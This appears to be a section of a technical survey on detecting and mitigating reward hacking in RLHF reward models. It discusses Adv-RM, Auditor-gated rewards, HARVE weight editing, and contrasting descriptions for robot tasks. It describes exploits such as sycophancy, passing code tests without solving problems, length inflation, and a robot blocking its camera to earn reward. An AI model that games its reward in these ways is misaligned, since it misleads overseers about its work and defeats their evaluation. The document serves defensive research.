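A reward model computes a long list of numbers for each response before reducing the list to one score. Several methods use this internal representation to detect exploitation.

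Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker writes responses that score high, and the Auditor, a small classifier, reads the internal representation and estimates the probability A that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns more when it fools the Auditor. Afterwards, a new policy trains on the reward

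R_gated = R · A^γ

where γ controls how severely the Auditor's doubts reduce the reward. With γ = 2 and a score of 10, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 7.9 points and one with A = 0.21 keeps 0.44. (A negative score would rise towards zero instead, so the formula makes sense only for positive scores.) Those two probabilities are the Auditor's averages for good and exploitative responses in a test where the reward model had scored both groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89.

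Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses really are good, so labelling them all as exploitative would create errors. Beigi and colleagues filter them using

S = (1 − C) · G

G is how much higher the Hacker's response scores than the response people preferred. C is the cosine between two directions in the internal representation, from the rejected response to the preferred response and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and S is 0.15. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the Hacker's response is a likely exploit.

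Beigi and colleagues measured three kinds of exploitation, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and code gaming (passing a programming test without solving the problem). The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "Retrained reward model" was retrained in the ordinary way on the Hacker's responses, without an Auditor.

| | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
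|---|---|---|---|
| before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

This comparison is valuable because it measures exploitation directly and a different team found that Adv-RM reduced exploitation substantially. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases that Adv-RM's two reward models share. Without the filter, code gaming was 27.9% instead of 18.4%, even with an Auditor.

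Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage over retraining to its continuous monitoring of the policy, whereas retraining is a single repair that the policy can eventually get around. But they freeze the Auditor before the final policy starts training, so the gated reward is also a fixed function that a policy might learn to exploit. A better explanation may be the repeated contest with the Hacker, during which they keep updating the Auditor and store up to 1,000 earlier responses that fooled it. When they kept only 250, code gaming rose to 25.0%.

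As with word edits and inserted text, protection transferred better to some kinds of exploit than to others. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor can also miss exploits that resemble what people preferred in the training data, including when those preferences were flawed.

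In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) detect exploitation without an adversary. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. In the representation that remains, exploitative responses lay far from the starting policy's responses. They confirmed this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets. The distance could replace Adv-RM's second reward model for finding suspicious responses. However, a large distance only shows that a response is unusual, and a policy that has learned to do something new and useful may also produce unusual responses.

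HARVE, which Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, introduced, changes the reward model without any training. The last step of most reward models multiplies the internal representation h by a list of weights w, so the score is w · h. HARVE collects pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed response, averages the difference between the flawed and good representations for each type of flaw, and removes those directions from the weights:

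w_new = w − α · P w

P w is the part of w that lies along the collected directions, and α controls how much of it to remove. For example, if w is (3, 4), the flawed direction is (1, 0), and α is 1, the new weights are (0, 4). A good response at (0, 1) still scores 4, while a flawed one at (1, 0.5) drops from 5 to 2.

Across eight reward models, HARVE raised accuracy on the types of flaw it targeted by 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The targeted examples were mostly legal and compliance questions, each with a good answer and a version of similar length that contained one planted flaw.

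The benchmark also includes responses that answer a related but different prompt, the error that contrasting descriptions are meant to correct. HARVE did not target these, but average accuracy on them rose from 66.8% to 72.5%. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies on the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether HARVE reduces exploitation.

### Comparison with contrasting descriptions

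| | Contrasting descriptions | Adversarial responses |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the description, with the behaviour fixed | the behaviour, with the prompt fixed |
| Source of the label | a validity check on the text, or a simulator's record | a second reward model, a rule or a person |
| Typical labelling error | the description is true after all (false negative) | the response is as good as the preferred one |
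| Behaviour covered | what the recordings contain | what the adversary can find |
| Main cost | writing and checking sentences | training the adversary |
| Tests with trained policies | only parts of the procedure | the full procedure, in RLHF |

The two methods correct different comparisons. Suppose a robot's reward model gives these invented scores:

| Behaviour | "open the middle drawer" | "open the top drawer" |
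|---|---|---|
| opens the middle drawer | 2 | 1 |
| opens the top drawer | 1 | 2 |
| blocks the camera | 4 | 4 |

Contrasting descriptions compare scores within a row. The first two rows are already in the right order, so there is little left to learn from them. But a policy has one instruction and looks for the behaviour that scores highest in that column, as an adversary would. Here that behaviour is blocking the camera. If someone then labels opening the middle drawer as better than blocking the camera, the Bradley–Terry loss on that pair is 2.13, and training raises the drawer score relative to the camera score. Comparing behaviours also limits the offset that can be added to every score in a row without changing the InfoNCE loss over descriptions.

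Comparisons within a column could in principle also teach the reward model to tell the drawers apart. The adversary would have to open the wrong drawer, and something would have to recognise that as a failure, which a second reward model may not do. Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-drawer failures about as highly as successes, so if Adv-RM attacked one and used the other to detect errors, it would probably miss that the attacked model confuses the drawers. The difference is explicit in a contrasting description, and a simulator can check it.

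Labelling errors are more serious in some tasks than in others. In a simulator, a program can check whether the robot opened the top drawer, so false negatives should be rare for simple instructions. With photographs or open-ended questions, both methods have to rely on fallible judges. Adversarial responses have an advantage because the Bradley–Terry loss needs only a ranking. A rejected response can have some merit as long as the preferred one is better, whereas a contrasting description has to be false.

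An adversary that searches for new behaviour can cover cases that recorded episodes lack. Adding false descriptions to those episodes can't expose the reward model to a robot blocking its camera if no recording contains it. This may be why swapping instructions only on expert episodes worked so badly on one BabyAI task. But an adversary doesn't guarantee good coverage either, since it may keep finding the same exploit or find behaviour that no ordinary policy would reach.

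Generating contrasting descriptions usually takes much less computing than training an adversary. A language model can write and check the descriptions without further training, whereas training the adversary took six-sevenths of the computing time in each round of Adv-RM. On a physical robot, the adversary would also have to carry out its attempts, some of which might break things.

The evidence from trained policies is stronger for adversarial responses than for contrasting descriptions. Adv-RM prolonged useful training in its developers' experiments and reduced exploitation in a separate team's comparison. Tests of description-based methods have used random swaps, similar instructions from a dataset or a fixed set of generated near misses, and they often also changed other parts of the training. But all the evidence for Adv-RM comes from language models, whose reward models have different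 weaknesses from those that judge images or video.

### Training on both

The two methods could share the same episodes. In a simulated kitchen, one round might look like this:

1. Train an adversary to get high scores for "open the middle drawer".
2. Use the simulator's record to find high-scoring attempts that failed.
3. Add each failure as a rejected behaviour for that instruction, paired with a success.
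4. Describe what the robot actually did. If it opened the top drawer, add "open the top drawer" as a true description of the attempt.
5. Generate contrasting descriptions of the same attempt, check them against the record and keep those that the reward model scores highly.
6. Retrain the reward model on the new examples together with those from earlier rounds.

Replacing Adv-RM's second reward model with the simulator's record removes the problem of shared blind spots for anything the simulator tracks. Steps 3 and 4 also produce a balanced set of examples. Pairing a middle-drawer attempt and a top-drawer attempt with both instructions gives two matches and two mismatches. Each instruction and each attempt appears in one match and one mismatch, so a reward model that uses only the wording, or only the robot's behaviour, can't get all four right. Pitis and colleagues balanced their chatbot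 data in a similar way.

Only half of this procedure would help against some exploits. If the robot blocks its camera, there may be no useful instruction that the behaviour fulfils, so the reward model would learn mainly from comparisons that rank the behaviour below a success. If the reward model confuses two drawers, the contrasting descriptions might be enough, as long as the recordings show both drawers.

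For chatbots, Bukharin and colleagues suggest using Adv-RM together with RRM, though they report no experiment that combines them. RRM's borrowed responses are mostly easy to recognise as off-topic. A more demanding version would take a response that fooled the reward model, write a prompt that it does answer, and train on the response under both prompts. This would work for a fluent answer to the wrong question, but not for nonsense, which answers no prompt and can only serve as a rejected response.

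Step 2 limits what the robot version could achieve, because a simulator may record the position of every drawer but not whether the robot scratched the cabinet or knocked over a cup on the way. An attempt that did either would count as a success, and retraining would teach the reward model to prefer it to safer attempts that failed.
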